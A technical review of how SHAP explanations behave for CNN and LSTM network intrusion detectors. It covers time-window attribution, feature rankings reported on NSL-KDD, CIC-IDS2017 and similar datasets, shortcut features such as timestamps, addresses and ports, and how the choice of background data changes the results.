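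Summing a feature's SHAP values over the flows in a window keeps the total over all features correct, but it hides when the feature mattered and lets opposite effects cancel. Suppose the error rate has SHAP values of $+0.30$, 0 and $-0.25$ over three flows, and the byte count has $+0.02$ in each. The sums are 0.05 and 0.06, so the byte count ranks first. Adding absolute values instead gives 0.55 and 0.06. Both kinds of sum remove the order of events, which is most of the explanation for an attack such as Slowloris, whose only trace is a drift over several flows. Averaging by position over many windows is also a problem, because the first flow depends on where the sliding window happened to start. The film-review example includes the same warning for text, where the first word differs from review to review.

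A column sum also differs from the SHAP value of the whole feature. For example, a score might rise from 0 to 1 only if the error rate is high in both of two flows and nobody has logged in. If these three cells are separate players, each gets 1/3, so the error rate totals 2/3. If the error rate over both flows counts as one player, it gets 1/2. A feature with more time steps gets more credit simply because it has more cells.

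TimeSHAP, which Bento and colleagues introduced in 2021 for recurrent neural networks, reduces the number of coalitions by using players larger than a single cell (one feature at one time step). A window of 20 flows and 1,520 cells has $2^{1520}$ coalitions of cells but only about a million coalitions of time steps. TimeSHAP runs KernelSHAP once with each time step as a player and once with each feature, over all time steps, as a player. It then examines individual cells only for the steps and features with the largest attributions. To reduce the number of model runs, it merges the oldest steps into a single player once their combined attribution is small enough.

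The SHAP library has since added similar tools, including a CoalitionExplainer for grouped features in version 0.48.0 (June 2025). Grouped methods like this build on the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that adds whole groups one after another, then splits each group's credit among its members. In the three-cell example, the error rate would get 1/2 as a group, or 1/4 for each of its two cells. An analyst can group the cells by feature or by flow, depending on the question.

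Grouping cells into one player is especially important when windows are padded. Moczkodan and Ragab padded short conversations with copies of the last real flow, so a window with four real flows ends in 17 identical rows. An explainer that works cell by cell treats the byte count in those rows as 17 players and divides the credit among them. It also scores windows that padding could never produce, in which some of the 17 cells hold the real byte count and others hold a background value. Treating the 17 cells as one player avoids both problems.

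## Which traffic features have SHAP studies found behind the alerts, and are they signs of attack?

SHAP studies of intrusion detectors usually present a global ranking of features and then argue that the top ones make sense to a security expert. They often do, since failed connections, unusual packet sizes and high packet rates tend to rank near the top. But a testbed can also make a feature predictive by accident, for instance by launching every attack from the same machine, and SHAP values don't distinguish such a feature from a real sign of attack.

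### Error rates and logins on NSL-KDD

Ayan and colleagues followed the usual procedure. They merged the 23 labels in their NSL-KDD file into five classes, trained a three-layer CNN and a three-layer LSTM on 80% of the records, and tested them on the other 20%.

The SHAP plots cover 100 test flows and only the DoS score, and the two detectors got different explainers. For the LSTM, they flattened the input and used KernelExplainer. For the CNN, they planned to use DeepExplainer, with GradientExplainer as the fallback, but both gave errors, and they do not state which one produced the published plot. In words, the results were:

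| | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest feature | `srv_serror_rate` | `logged_in` |
| Also influential | `dst_host_srv_serror_rate`, `serror_rate`, `dst_host_serror_rate`, `logged_in` | `srv_serror_rate`, `dst_host_srv_serror_rate`, `serror_rate` |
| Moderate | `protocol_type`, `count`, `flag` | `protocol_type`, `count`, `dst_host_serror_rate` |
| Weak | `wrong_fragment`, `rerror_rate` | `wrong_fragment`, `rerror_rate`, `hot` |

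The four features with `serror` in their names all measure the rate of SYN errors. They differ in whether they count connections to the same host or the same service, and in which window of recent traffic they cover. High SYN error rates and `logged_in = 0` raised the DoS score in both detectors.

The error rates are real signs of attack, since a SYN flood raises them on any network. But most of the DoS records in NSL-KDD come from a single SYN flood called neptune, so the ranking mainly describes neptune. The data also contain a few DoS attacks that send malformed packet fragments. The feature that would reveal them, `wrong_fragment`, scored low, probably because 100 test flows would include very few such attacks.

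`logged_in` is a weaker sign of attack. Ayan and colleagues say it is influential because DoS attacks typically do not involve legitimate logins. That is true, but DNS lookups don't involve logins either. In a SYN flood, the connections never open, so no login is possible and `logged_in` mostly repeats what the error rates already show.

Because the explainers differ as well as the detectors, the plots can't show whether the LSTM relies more on logins and the CNN more on errors. If Ayan and colleagues left KernelExplainer's ten-feature default in place, some of the LSTM's features may look weak because the explainer dropped them. SHAP also splits credit among the four error rates, as a later section explains, whereas `logged_in` has no near-duplicate to share credit with. The LSTM's plot gives no evidence about sequences, because each flow has only one time step.

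The reported performance figures are inconsistent. The text gives the CNN's macro-averaged recall (the plain average over the five classes) as 0.99, but the results table gives 0.84, which matches the average of the per-class figures. For the LSTM, the table gives a macro recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.93, but its per-class figures average about 0.80 and 0.82. By the per-class figures, the CNN is better than the LSTM on both measures, the reverse of what the abstract reports. Much of this depends on the user-to-root class. A fifth of its 52 records is about ten, so one more detection would change either detector's recall on that class by roughly ten points.

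Both detectors already score 0.99 on the only class with an explanation. Explaining user-to-root alerts would be more useful to an analyst, since about half of the CNN's alerts for that class were wrong.

Ayan and colleagues also surveyed fifteen Bangladeshi cybersecurity specialists, who filled in a personality questionnaire, worked through a case study in an interactive interface, and then rated the system's trustworthiness, reliability and usability on five-point scales. The statistic they report is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing. It was 0.90 for trust, 0.90 for reliability and 0.60 for usability. A group that consistently distrusted the system could also produce an alpha of 0.90. Ayan and colleagues describe no comparison group that worked without SHAP plots and no measure of whether the specialists judged alerts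 correctly. They plan to add behavioural measures and more participants.

### Rankings on newer datasets

Abdelhady, Hussein and Gad (2026), in *Privacy-preserving intrusion detection in IoT smart homes*, built a hybrid CNN-LSTM for CICIoT2023, a dataset of traffic from 105 smart-home and other connected devices. The detector reads windows of ten flows with 39 features each. They scaled the SHAP values for one alert about Mirai, a family of malware that recruits devices into a botnet, so that the largest is 1. Protocol type ranks first, followed by the number of RST flags (0.62), which abort a connection, average packet size (0.59), minimum packet size (0.57) and total size (0.48).

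Abdelhady and colleagues computed these SHAP values on a random forest trained to imitate the CNN-LSTM, which is much faster than running SHAP on the neural network itself. On windows the forest had not seen, it gave the same label as the neural network 92% of the time. But SHAP explains the score rather than the label, and the forest's scores matched the neural network's with an R² of only 0.70, so the SHAP values don't account for about 30% of the variation in the neural network's scores.

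In the later and better-scoring version of the study, Abdelhady and colleagues built each window from ten consecutive flows of the same class, which gave the detector ten pieces of evidence for one answer. Nobody can build such windows on a live network, because the labels aren't known in advance. Without windows, macro-averaged F1 fell from 90% to 62%, and some of that difference probably comes from using the labels to sort the flows.

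For a GRU detector in a software-defined network, where a central controller installs the traffic rules, *An Explainable Federated Intrusion Detection Framework for SDN* lists abnormal packet sizes, anomalies in connection signalling, bursts and irregular timing. CIC-IDS2017 allows a closer comparison, because several recent studies ran SHAP on it with different kinds of detector:

- *Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) used a detector trained by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and reward.
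- *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks* used a deep autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input.
- Kılıç and Şengül (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used two tree ensembles, a random forest and XGBoost.

| Detector | Dataset | Features near the top |
|---|---|---|
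| CNN-LSTM hybrid (via a random forest) | CICIoT2023 | protocol type, RST count, average and minimum packet size |
| Reinforcement learning | CIC-IDS2017 | variance and spread of packet length, packets per second, PSH flags |
| Autoencoder | CIC-IDS2017 | shortest and longest gaps between packets, shortest forward packet |
| Random forest | CIC-IDS2017 | packet length statistics, bytes per direction, ports, TCP window sizes |
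| XGBoost | CIC-IDS2017 | packet sizes, ports, gaps between packets, packet rates |

Packet size appears in every row, and timing or packet rate in three of the five. The studies agree on families of features rather than on specific ones. The reinforcement-learning detector and the autoencoder learned from the same dataset but share no top feature, although two of their top features, packets per second and the gaps between packets, measure nearly the same thing.

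The studies interpret these features in terms of attacks, and such interpretations are easy to find. The autoencoder study interprets a very short gap between packets as a sign of flooding and a long one as a sign of a slow attack or reconnaissance. Both interpretations are reasonable, but together they cover both ends of the scale, so almost any SHAP plot of packet timing would have seemed to confirm that the detector was relying on sensible evidence.

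The reinforcement-learning study also takes the size of its SHAP values as evidence of a sharper decision boundary on CIC-IDS2017, where they run from about −50 to +35, than on UNSW-NB15, where they run from −3 to +3.5. But if a score has no fixed scale, the score and its SHAP values can be ten times larger for reasons unrelated to how well the score separates attacks from benign traffic.

### How a shortcut feature gets a high SHAP value

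The software-defined-network study concludes from its SHAP analysis that the detector relies on "meaningful intrusion indicators rather than arbitrary correlations". SHAP values can't support that conclusion, because they are computed only from the detector, the flow and the background data, and don't show why a feature predicted the label in the training data.

A small invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a testbed ran all its attacks on one Wednesday afternoon. Let $t$ be 1 for flows from that afternoon and 0 otherwise, let $s$ again be the error rate, and suppose training produced the detector

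$$f = 0.05 + 0.6\,t + 0.3\,s,$$

which raises an alert above 0.5. The background data are one benign flow with $t=0$ and $s=0$, so the base value is 0.05. An attack from that afternoon with $s=1$ scores 0.95, with SHAP values of 0.6 for $t$ and 0.3 for $s$. These values are exact, they pass the additivity check, and they describe the detector correctly, since it does respond mainly to the time.

The same attack a week later has $t=0$ and scores 0.35, so the detector misses it. A harmless flow from the Wednesday afternoon scores 0.65 and triggers an alert. A reader can't predict either mistake from the SHAP values of the first attack without knowing when the attacks took place.

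In the software-defined-network study, removing the top-ranked features also reduced accuracy substantially, which shows that the detector uses them but not that they are signs of attack. In the example here, setting $t$ to its background value would drop the attack's score from 0.95 to 0.35, even though $t$ is a pure shortcut feature.

An IP address at the top of a SHAP ranking should look suspicious, as a timestamp would, but researchers still feed addresses to detectors. In *Attention integrated deep learning models for interpretable multi-class IoT intrusion detection*, Raman, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained CNN, LSTM and GRU detectors on packets from a small network with a smart speaker and a Wi-Fi camera. They split each source and destination IP address into four numbers, so eight inputs describe which machines were communicating.

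Ports are harder to judge. A port may matter because web attacks target a web server's port, or because the testbed aimed its attacks at one server on one port. *An Explainable LSTM-Based Intrusion Detection System Optimized by Firefly Algorithm* uses LIME to explain a DoS alert, and the destination port is among the most influential features. In *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), which explains an LSTM on real alerts, the internal port is one of the two features named. Neither explanation can show which reason applies.

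Packet sizes can depend on the attack tool and its default settings, though they seem the least misleading of these features. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite work by Catillo and colleagues showing that many DoS attacks in public datasets either would not work or assume unrealistic configurations. A detector that learned the packet sizes of such an attack may have learned little about attacks that work.

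SHAP can narrow down which features might be spurious, so that someone who knows the testbed can check ten features instead of eighty. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of shortcuts in encrypted-traffic classifiers, describes combining explanation methods with domain knowledge to find such features. It also covers methods that examine the training process. These rely on the assumption that a model learns shortcuts early because they are easier to learn than the real pattern.

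### Earlier warnings: dataset audits and decision trees

Engelen and colleagues audited CIC-IDS2017 in 2021, and Liu and colleagues audited it together with CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in 2022. According to Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, the two audits found systematic construction errors and labels that depended on the attackers' IP addresses and the recording times. Such labels count a harmless or failed connection from the attacking machine as an attack if it falls within the scheduled period. Engelen and colleagues also found that the flow meter ended some TCP connections too early and recorded the leftover packets as separate flows. A detector trained on these fragments could learn that a few tiny packets mean an attack, and SHAP would then rank packet length highly because of the flow meter's error.

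*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced TRUSTEE, a tool that trains a decision tree to imitate a detector, using the detector's own outputs as labels. It repeats this many times, cuts each good tree down to the few branches that handle most of the traffic, and keeps the tree that agrees best with the others. A network engineer can read the final tree as a set of rules with thresholds. In one case, a CNN separated VPN traffic from other traffic with excellent scores, but the tree showed that the CNN relied on bytes that differed because of how the two kinds of traffic had been recorded.

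A decision tree is more useful than a bar chart here because it shows the values at which it splits the traffic. An engineer may accept a bar chart showing that packet length matters, but is more likely to question a rule that splits the traffic at one odd value, though the engineer still has to know where that value came from.

Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied KernelSHAP and TRUSTEE, which approximates a detector with a decision tree, to four published detectors. Kitsune and ENIDrift use groups of autoencoders, HorusEye uses a single autoencoder, and HELAD combines an autoencoder with an LSTM. The main results are for a recording of a Mirai infection. Fidelity is the R² between the tree's outputs and the detector's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Agreement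 is the share of features on a path of the tree that also rank highly in SHAP, averaged over three groups of samples.

| Detector | Fidelity of the unpruned tree | Agreement of TRUSTEE and SHAP | Overlap of SHAP's top ten over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.167 | 0.933 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 0.381 | 1.000 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.0 | 0.133 |
| HELAD | 0.0 | none | none |

Kumar and Thing conclude that the two methods agree for HorusEye and conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift. But the HorusEye tree predicts the detector's output worse than a constant would, so agreement with it means little. They report an average of 0.167 for Kitsune, but the three scores they list (0.4, 0.6 and 0.1) average 0.37, which would put Kitsune about level with HorusEye. ENIDrift's inputs are components of a learned vector, with names like f115, so SHAP can rank them but nobody can tell what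 traffic they represent.

HELAD, the only one of the four with an LSTM, has no SHAP results. The first attempt, with 200,000 packets, failed because the software tried to allocate 335 GiB of memory for an array of 2,248 by 20,000,000 numbers. These dimensions suggest that every packet was used as background data, since 2,248 is the default number of coalitions for 100 features and 20,000,000 is 200,000 packets times 100 features. With 100 background packets, the same array would take about 0.17 GiB. A second attempt, with 20,000 packets, stalled because the LSTM took too long to train.

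Kumar and Thing set out partly to find hidden correlations and do not explicitly report one, but their results give reason to suspect one. SHAP's strongest features for Kitsune were packet counts over recent time windows, and in the Mirai recording roughly the first 120,000 packets are benign and the remaining 640,000 are attack traffic. A rise in packet counts is a plausible sign of a botnet, but it also marks the point where the recording switches from one label to the other, and neither SHAP nor TRUSTEE can distinguish the two.

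### One attacking machine and one time slot per attack

Roy and Minu first looked for shortcut features in the data, then measured what detectors gained from them. They did not use SHAP, a CNN or an LSTM.

The CyberFlowIoT-GICAP dataset has 3.6 million flow records from smart devices, with seven kinds of attack spread over 126 capture files. One kind is a man-in-the-middle attack (MITM), in which the attacker relays traffic between two machines. The other six kinds account for 680,865 flows, and 677,429 of them (99.5%) came from one machine. The testbed ran its attacks one after another, so each kind falls in a separate period.

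They then trained detectors on four versions of the features. The main test split the data by capture file, so no file supplied both training and test flows. The scores below are macro-F1 in percent, which here is the plain average of the F1 for benign flows and the F1 for attacks.

| Features | LightGBM (boosted trees) | Feedforward neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, ports, application data, addresses | 88.36 | 88.66 | 89.86 |
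| The same without addresses | 88.07 | 88.65 | 89.33 |
| Behaviour only | 92.58 | 92.55 | 90.62 |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.28 | 84.07 | 90.62 |

Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's score by almost seven points, but this overall gain is not conclusive because the score for behaviour features alone varied by about eight points over three random splits. The gain is clear for the MITM attack, where LightGBM's recall rose from 36% to 99.5% and varied by less than half a point. MITM flows look like ordinary local traffic, and the tree model learned their timing instead.

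The addresses mattered less than you would expect from the 99.5%. Removing them changed the scores by half a point or less, and removing ports and application data as well raised the scores. A detector can barely use an obvious shortcut in its dataset and may rely on a less obvious one. When the detector used behaviour alone, recall on DNS beaconing, where malware contacts its controller through regular DNS queries, fell from 28% to zero, which Roy and Minu blame on memorised addresses. But that version also lacked ports and application data, so losing any of the three could have caused the drop.

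The effect of a shortcut also depends on the kind of detector. The linear classifier gained nothing from it, because a weighted sum can't isolate several separate periods of time. The neural network's recall on the MITM attack rose from 36% to 66%, but its recall on DoS fell from 99.9% to an average of 72.5%. The reported variation of 47.6 points is consistent with two runs near 100% and one near 18%. CNN and LSTM detectors may behave more like this neural network than like the trees, though Roy and Minu did not test them.

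The tree models and the neural network detected more than 99.8% of DoS floods and network scans from traffic behaviour alone, without shortcuts. This supports the SHAP studies that ranked packet rates and failed connections highest for floods. It also suggests that SHAP rankings are more trustworthy for conspicuous attacks than for stealthy ones.

### Tests that expose a shortcut feature

Roy and Minu's results also show what each kind of test can find.

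| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train again without the feature | How much the detector gained from it | Whether the gain was legitimate |
| Keep capture files apart | Patterns that belong to one session | A shortcut common to all captures |
| Test on another network | Anything that fails to carry over | Which feature caused the failure |

LightGBM's attack recall without addresses was 80% when Roy and Minu kept captures apart. It rose to 94% when they split flows at random, because flows from the same session were then in both the training and test data. The timestamp shortcut still worked with captures kept apart, giving a macro-F1 of 99.28% against 99.57% for the random split. The held-out captures of each attack came from the same part of the calendar as the training captures, so the model could still identify attacks by date. Exposing that shortcut requires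 a test set from a different period, or training without timestamps.

Removing a feature is most informative when the model is also tested on data from a different network. A drop in accuracy on the original dataset could mean the feature was either a real sign of attack or a shortcut, but if accuracy rises on the other network, the feature was probably doing harm.

Kılıç and Şengül ran this combined test with SHAP rankings. They dropped addresses, timestamps and flow identifiers, trained a random forest and XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017, and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 without retraining. On held-out CIC-IDS2017 flows, accuracy exceeded 99.9%, and XGBoost reached a macro-F1 of 0.994 over eight classes. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, macro-F1 fell to 0.127 for the random forest and 0.119 for XGBoost, although accuracy was still around 83%. If about 83% of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 flows are benign, a detector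 that labelled every flow benign would have a macro-F1 of about 0.11.

They then retrained the random forest on smaller sets of features. The 20 features that SHAP ranked highest raised its macro-F1 on the second dataset from 0.127 to 0.166, while 20 hand-picked features gave 0.122. Removing the ports from the SHAP selection raised it to 0.208. SHAP therefore found useful features but also gave a high rank to ports, which made the detector worse on the second dataset. Any study that uses SHAP to choose a detector's inputs, as *A high performance hybrid LSTM CNN secure architecture for IoT environments* does, runs the same risk, because SHAP is likely to rank a strong shortcut feature highly.

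Kılıç and Şengül suggest that the ports reflected the services on the first network. Another possible explanation is that they filled in zero where the 2018 data lacked a source or destination port, so the random forest may have been reacting to a port number that no flow had used. Dropping the ports would help in either case. XGBoost did not improve with any of the smaller sets, scoring between 0.114 and 0.119.

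The SHAP rankings were very consistent across sample sizes. The random forest's rankings from 400 and 10,000 flows had a correlation of 0.991 and the same top 20 features. For XGBoost, 17 of the top 20 features matched. Both detectors had learned CIC-IDS2017 thoroughly, and the rankings reliably showed what they had learned from it, including what they had learned about ports.

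## How much does the choice of background data change the answer?

SHAP values are measured from the base value, so the choice of background data determines which flows a given flow's score is compared with.

The choice of background can change the SHAP values for the invented detector from the first section, $f = 0.1 + 0.5\,s + 0.4\,s\,(1-l)$, where $s$ is the error rate and $l$ is 1 if the user is logged in and 0 otherwise. The alert ($s=1$, $l=0$) scores 1.0. With one quiet flow from a logged-in user as the background ($s=0$, $l=1$, score 0.1), the SHAP values were 0.7 for $s$ and 0.2 for $l$.

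Now suppose the background flow comes from a server outage. The user is logged in, but connections keep failing because the server is down, so $s=1$, $l=1$ and the score is 0.6. The alert has the same error rate, so swapping one value for the other changes nothing and $s$ gets 0. The missing login gets the whole 0.4 difference between the two scores. An analyst who sees the first explanation would look into the failed connections, and one who sees the second would ignore them.

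If the background contains both flows, the values are 0.35 for $s$ and 0.30 for $l$, halfway between the two explanations. This holds for any background. The worth of a coalition is an average over background flows, and the Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_i^{(k)},$$

where $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ with flow $k$ as the only background flow. If a share $p$ of the background consists of outage flows and the rest of quiet ones, then $\phi_s = 0.7(1-p)$ and $\phi_l = 0.2(1+p)$. The login overtakes the error rate once $p$ exceeds 5/9, although the detector and the alert are still the same.

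### Four common backgrounds

Suppose that 80% of the flows on an invented network are benign and 20% are attacks identical to the alert. Of the benign flows, 5% come from outages and the others are quiet. Four common choices of background then give these results for the alert:

| Background | Base value | $s$ | $l$ | Why does the alert score higher than... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign only | 0.125 | 0.665 | 0.21 | ordinary traffic? |
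| Mixed, in the proportions of the data | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.17 | the average flow, attacks included? |
| Class-balanced | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | an even mix of benign and attack flows? |
| All zeros | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | a row in which every feature is 0? |

A benign-only background suits alert handling, because the analyst wants to know what sets a flagged flow apart from normal traffic. It requires flows that are known to be benign, which are easy to get from a labelled dataset but harder from a live network. A few mislabelled flows do little harm. An undetected copy of the attack being explained contributes zero to every SHAP value, so if 10% of the background consists of such copies, all the values shrink by 10% and their order stays the same.

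The usual choice is a mixed background, drawn at random from the training data. Ayan and colleagues used 100 training flows. About 53% of the NSL-KDD training file is normal traffic and about 36% is denial of service, most of it the neptune flood. In a random sample of 100 flows, a neptune alert is compared with roughly 30 near-copies of itself, which pull all its SHAP values towards zero. For other attacks, the order of the features can also change. A port scan with few SYN errors could get a large SHAP value for its low error rate because a third of the background has a high one. NSL-KDD comes from a testbed, and attacks are a far smaller share of traffic on most real networks.

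With five classes, a class-balanced background of 100 flows has 20 from each class, so 80 are attack traffic, and 20 of those come from the 52 user-to-root records. This is an odd baseline for judging whether a flow is an attack, but it can help show what separates one kind of attack from the rest. A background of only probing flows works better for a narrower question, such as why the detector chose denial of service over probing.

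An all-zero background is probably the hardest to interpret, although it looks neutral. The alert has $l=0$, the same as the background, so the login flag gets a SHAP value of exactly zero however much the detector relies on it. Ayan and colleagues found that `logged_in = 0` raised the denial-of-service score, and an all-zero background would have hidden that effect. The meaning of zero also depends on the preprocessing. After scaling to the range 0 to 1, zero is each feature's lowest value in the data, and for an integer-coded protocol it is whichever protocol was assigned code 0. After standardisation, zero is each feature's mean. If each protocol has its own column, a row of zeros is an impossible flow because it has no protocol, a problem the next section covers.

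### More flows reduce noise but don't fix the mix

Random sampling adds noise on top of these differences. If 5% of the benign traffic on the invented network is outage flows, a sample of 100 has five of them on average but may well have three or eight. The SHAP value of $s$ averages 0.665 over many such samples, with a standard deviation of

$$0.7\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{K}},$$

which is about 0.015 for $K=100$ and 0.005 for $K=1{,}000$. Ten times as many flows cut the noise by a factor of about three.

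A larger sample does not correct a background drawn from the wrong traffic. If the analyst samples a week without outages, $s$ gets 0.7 at any sample size. If all the flows come from the afternoon of the outage, $s$ gets 0. Repeating either calculation would give the same result, so it would not reveal the problem.

Rare traffic falls between the two cases. A type of flow that makes up 0.5% of traffic is missing from about 61% of random samples of 100 but from less than 1% of samples of 1,000. If the analyst knows the groups, a sample with a set number of flows from each group is better than a purely random one. In this example, taking exactly 95 quiet flows and 5 outage flows removes the sampling noise, because the flows within each group are identical.

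The standard measurement of sampling noise comes from medicine. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained a small feedforward neural network on intensive-care records to predict which patients would die. They drew 100 random backgrounds of each size from 100 to 1,000 patient records, ran DeepExplainer on 13,476 patients, and measured how much each SHAP value varied from one background to the next.

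For heart rate, the variance of the SHAP values, summed over all patients, fell from 26.7 with 100 background records to 5.2 with 1,000. This fall of about fivefold was the smallest among the 21 measurements. The median fall was about thirteenfold, and the expected fall in theory was tenfold. Averaged over patients, the heart-rate variances correspond to standard deviations of about 0.045 and 0.020 in the predicted probability of death. For platelet count, the noisiest measurement, the standard deviations were about 0.16 and 0.04. About 9% of the patients died, so with 100 background records the noise in a single SHAP value could be larger than the average risk of death.

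The global ranking of features was more stable than the individual values. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and compared which features fell in each. The average overlap between two rankings was 0.87 with 100 background records and 0.92 with 1,000, where 1 means identical quarters. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle two. A stricter score, borrowed from machine translation, counts neighbouring pairs that stay in the same order, and it rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. It is therefore much safer to say that a feature is among the most important than to say that it ranks third.

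Yuan and colleagues recommend the largest background the user's computing resources allow, up to the whole training set. Sampling noise could well be larger on flow records than on their data, since byte counts and durations have extreme outliers. They tested only sampling noise, because they drew every background from the same training data.

### Comparing backgrounds with expert judgement

To test the composition of a background, researchers need some standard for a good explanation. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) used two datasets in which people had marked the features that indicated each anomaly. One contains accounting records from a simulated company, and the other contains photographs of wire mesh, some with defects. For the accounting data, the study trained an autoencoder on 32,337 normal records and used KernelSHAP to explain 86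 fraudulent ones.

The SHAP explanations compared here differ only in the reference that stands in for missing features. The mean, all-zero and nearest-neighbour references are each a single row. The fourth, which Takeishi and Kawahara proposed, changes with each coalition, the set of features treated as present. It keeps those features fixed and searches nearby for values of the others that make the detector's anomaly score as low as possible. In the scores below, 100 would mean that SHAP ranked every marked feature above all the others.

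| Reference | Fraud records | Wire-mesh images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the training data | 74.4 | 64.5 |
| All zeros | 82.1 | 67.8 |
| Nearest normal example | 56.0 | 66.8 |
| Optimised for each coalition | 88.6 | 57.7 |

On the fraud records, the choice of reference moved the score by more than 30 points. The optimised reference was the best on the fraud records and the worst on the images, although the differences on the images were small compared with the 15 to 21 point spread between individual anomalies. Tritscher and colleagues traced the failure on the images to the search, which had produced pictures that no person could tell from the defective original but that the detector scored as normal. The defect was still there, so the coalition scores no longer measured the effect of removing it.

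The invented detector illustrates one possible reason why the nearest normal example did badly as a background on the fraud records. Of the two benign flows, the outage flow is closer to the alert because it has the same error rate. With the outage flow as the background, the error rate gets a SHAP value of zero, which an expert who had marked the error rate as suspicious would count as a miss. But the explanation correctly shows how the alert differs from the outage flow.

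*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) picks a separate background for each anomaly from the data points most similar to it, so that the values SHAP substitutes for the original ones suit the context. In an intrusion detector, this method would give each alert its own base value, so a global feature ranking would average SHAP values measured against different backgrounds.

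These scores measure how well explanations match human judgment, not how well they match the detector's behavior. If a detector doesn't use a feature that an auditor marked, an accurate explanation scores lower for leaving it out. Tritscher and colleagues chose detectors that performed well to limit this effect, but a detector can classify traffic correctly using features an auditor wouldn't mark.

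Tritscher and other colleagues then ran a similar study on intrusion detectors, *Evaluating feature relevance XAI in network intrusion detection*. It measured how well different detectors found attacks and how good their SHAP explanations were, while varying the replacement data. According to an announcement by the research group behind the study, the University of Würzburg's Data Science Chair (2023), SHAP could give high-quality explanations. However, default settings and common choices of replacement data "do not transfer across different detection models", so a background that worked for one detector could fail for another.

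Suppose two detectors both give an alert a score of 0.9, but the first scores an all-zero background row at 0.1 and the second scores it at 0.8. SHAP has 0.8 to distribute among the features for the first detector and only 0.1 for the second. If a detector was trained only on benign traffic, its training data contained no all-zero rows, so its score for one is largely arbitrary. It is therefore worth checking the base value, which is the detector's score for the background, before reading the bar chart. If the base value is close to the alert's score, the detector already classifies the background as an attack, and the SHAP values can't show much about why it classifies the alert as one.

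In 2024 the group tried to avoid fixed replacement values. According to the Data Science Chair's announcement, *Generative Inpainting for Shapley-Value-Based Anomaly Explanation* uses diffusion models, a type of generative neural network, to adapt Shapley-value explanations to anomaly detection. The code, in LSX-UniWue's *XAI-diffusion* repository, trains a diffusion model on a dataset and uses it to fill in the missing features of each coalition. It covers the fraud records and CIDDS-001, the emulated small-business traffic, with marked features for both. An ordinary SHAP installation can't run it unless users overwrite part of KernelExplainer by hand.

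### Recent tests on intrusion data

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, switched SHAP to benign-only backgrounds on NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. With KernelSHAP, they also repaired artificial flows that broke protocol rules. They measured faithfulness with a correlation that is high if replacing the top-ranked features with their mean values changes the model's score in line with the SHAP values. For a feedforward neural network, this correlation averaged 0.63 across the four datasets before the change and 0.62 after it.

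The background may still matter despite this result, because two different explanations can get the same faithfulness score, as the quiet and outage backgrounds suggest, and an average over four datasets can hide changes in opposite directions. The test also involves its own choice of reference, since it replaces features with their means. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave experiments that separate the effects of the reference and the repairs to future work.

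They made a larger change for two methods that compare a flow with a single reference, replacing the all-zero row with a real training flow that the detector scored near its decision threshold. The explanation then shows what pushed the score above the threshold, which suits an automatic rule that blocks a machine above a certain score. Average faithfulness rose from 0.51 to 0.54 for DeepLIFT. It fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for integrated gradients, which averages gradients between the reference and the flow, though the new version also changed the points at which it computed the gradients. As in the Würzburg study, a reference that helps in one setup can hurt in another.

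*RelShap* (2026), a study of Shapley explanations for related columns in tables, argues that the exact choice of reference data has a negligible effect if the data follow the same distribution as the training data, and that the danger comes from skewed or manipulated backgrounds. That is reasonable for the choice the paper discusses, between the training set and the full dataset. But benign-only and mixed backgrounds can both come from the training data and still give different values, as the table for the invented network shows.

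The condition is also hard to meet after deployment. A detector trained on CIC-IDS2017 learned from the scripted traffic of 25 users. If SHAP uses that traffic as background data to explain the detector's alerts on a company network, any feature that differs between the two networks can get credit in every alert, including false alarms. Recent benign flows from the company's network would give the analyst a more useful comparison, even though they differ from the training data. There seem to be no direct tests of this choice for CNN or LSTM intrusion detectors.

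### Background flows and explained flows

Background flows determine the baseline each SHAP value is measured against and how noisy that value is, while explained flows determine which traffic a global ranking describes. The numbers of background and explained flows are easy to confuse, especially when they are equal, as in Ayan and colleagues' study.

Explaining more flows doesn't average out errors in the background, because every explanation uses the same background. If a background sample of 100 flows happens to have eight outage flows instead of five, the error rate gets a SHAP value of 0.644 instead of 0.665 in every copy of the alert, whether the analyst explains ten copies or 10,000. The close match that Kılıç and Şengül found between rankings from 400 and 10,000 explained flows is therefore not evidence about the background. A larger background also can't make up for explaining too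 few attacks of a rare kind.

The number of detector runs KernelExplainer needs grows with both the number of flows explained and the number of background flows. The 21 million runs that explain 100 NSL-KDD flows against 100 background flows would explain only ten flows against 1,000. The larger background is the better use of that time for a single alert, but a global ranking over ten flows would be nearly worthless. GradientExplainer doesn't slow down in the same way, but it makes 200 draws by default, so each explanation uses at most 200 background flows even if the analyst supplies 1,000. The extra flows have little effect on a single explanation unless the number of draws also rises.

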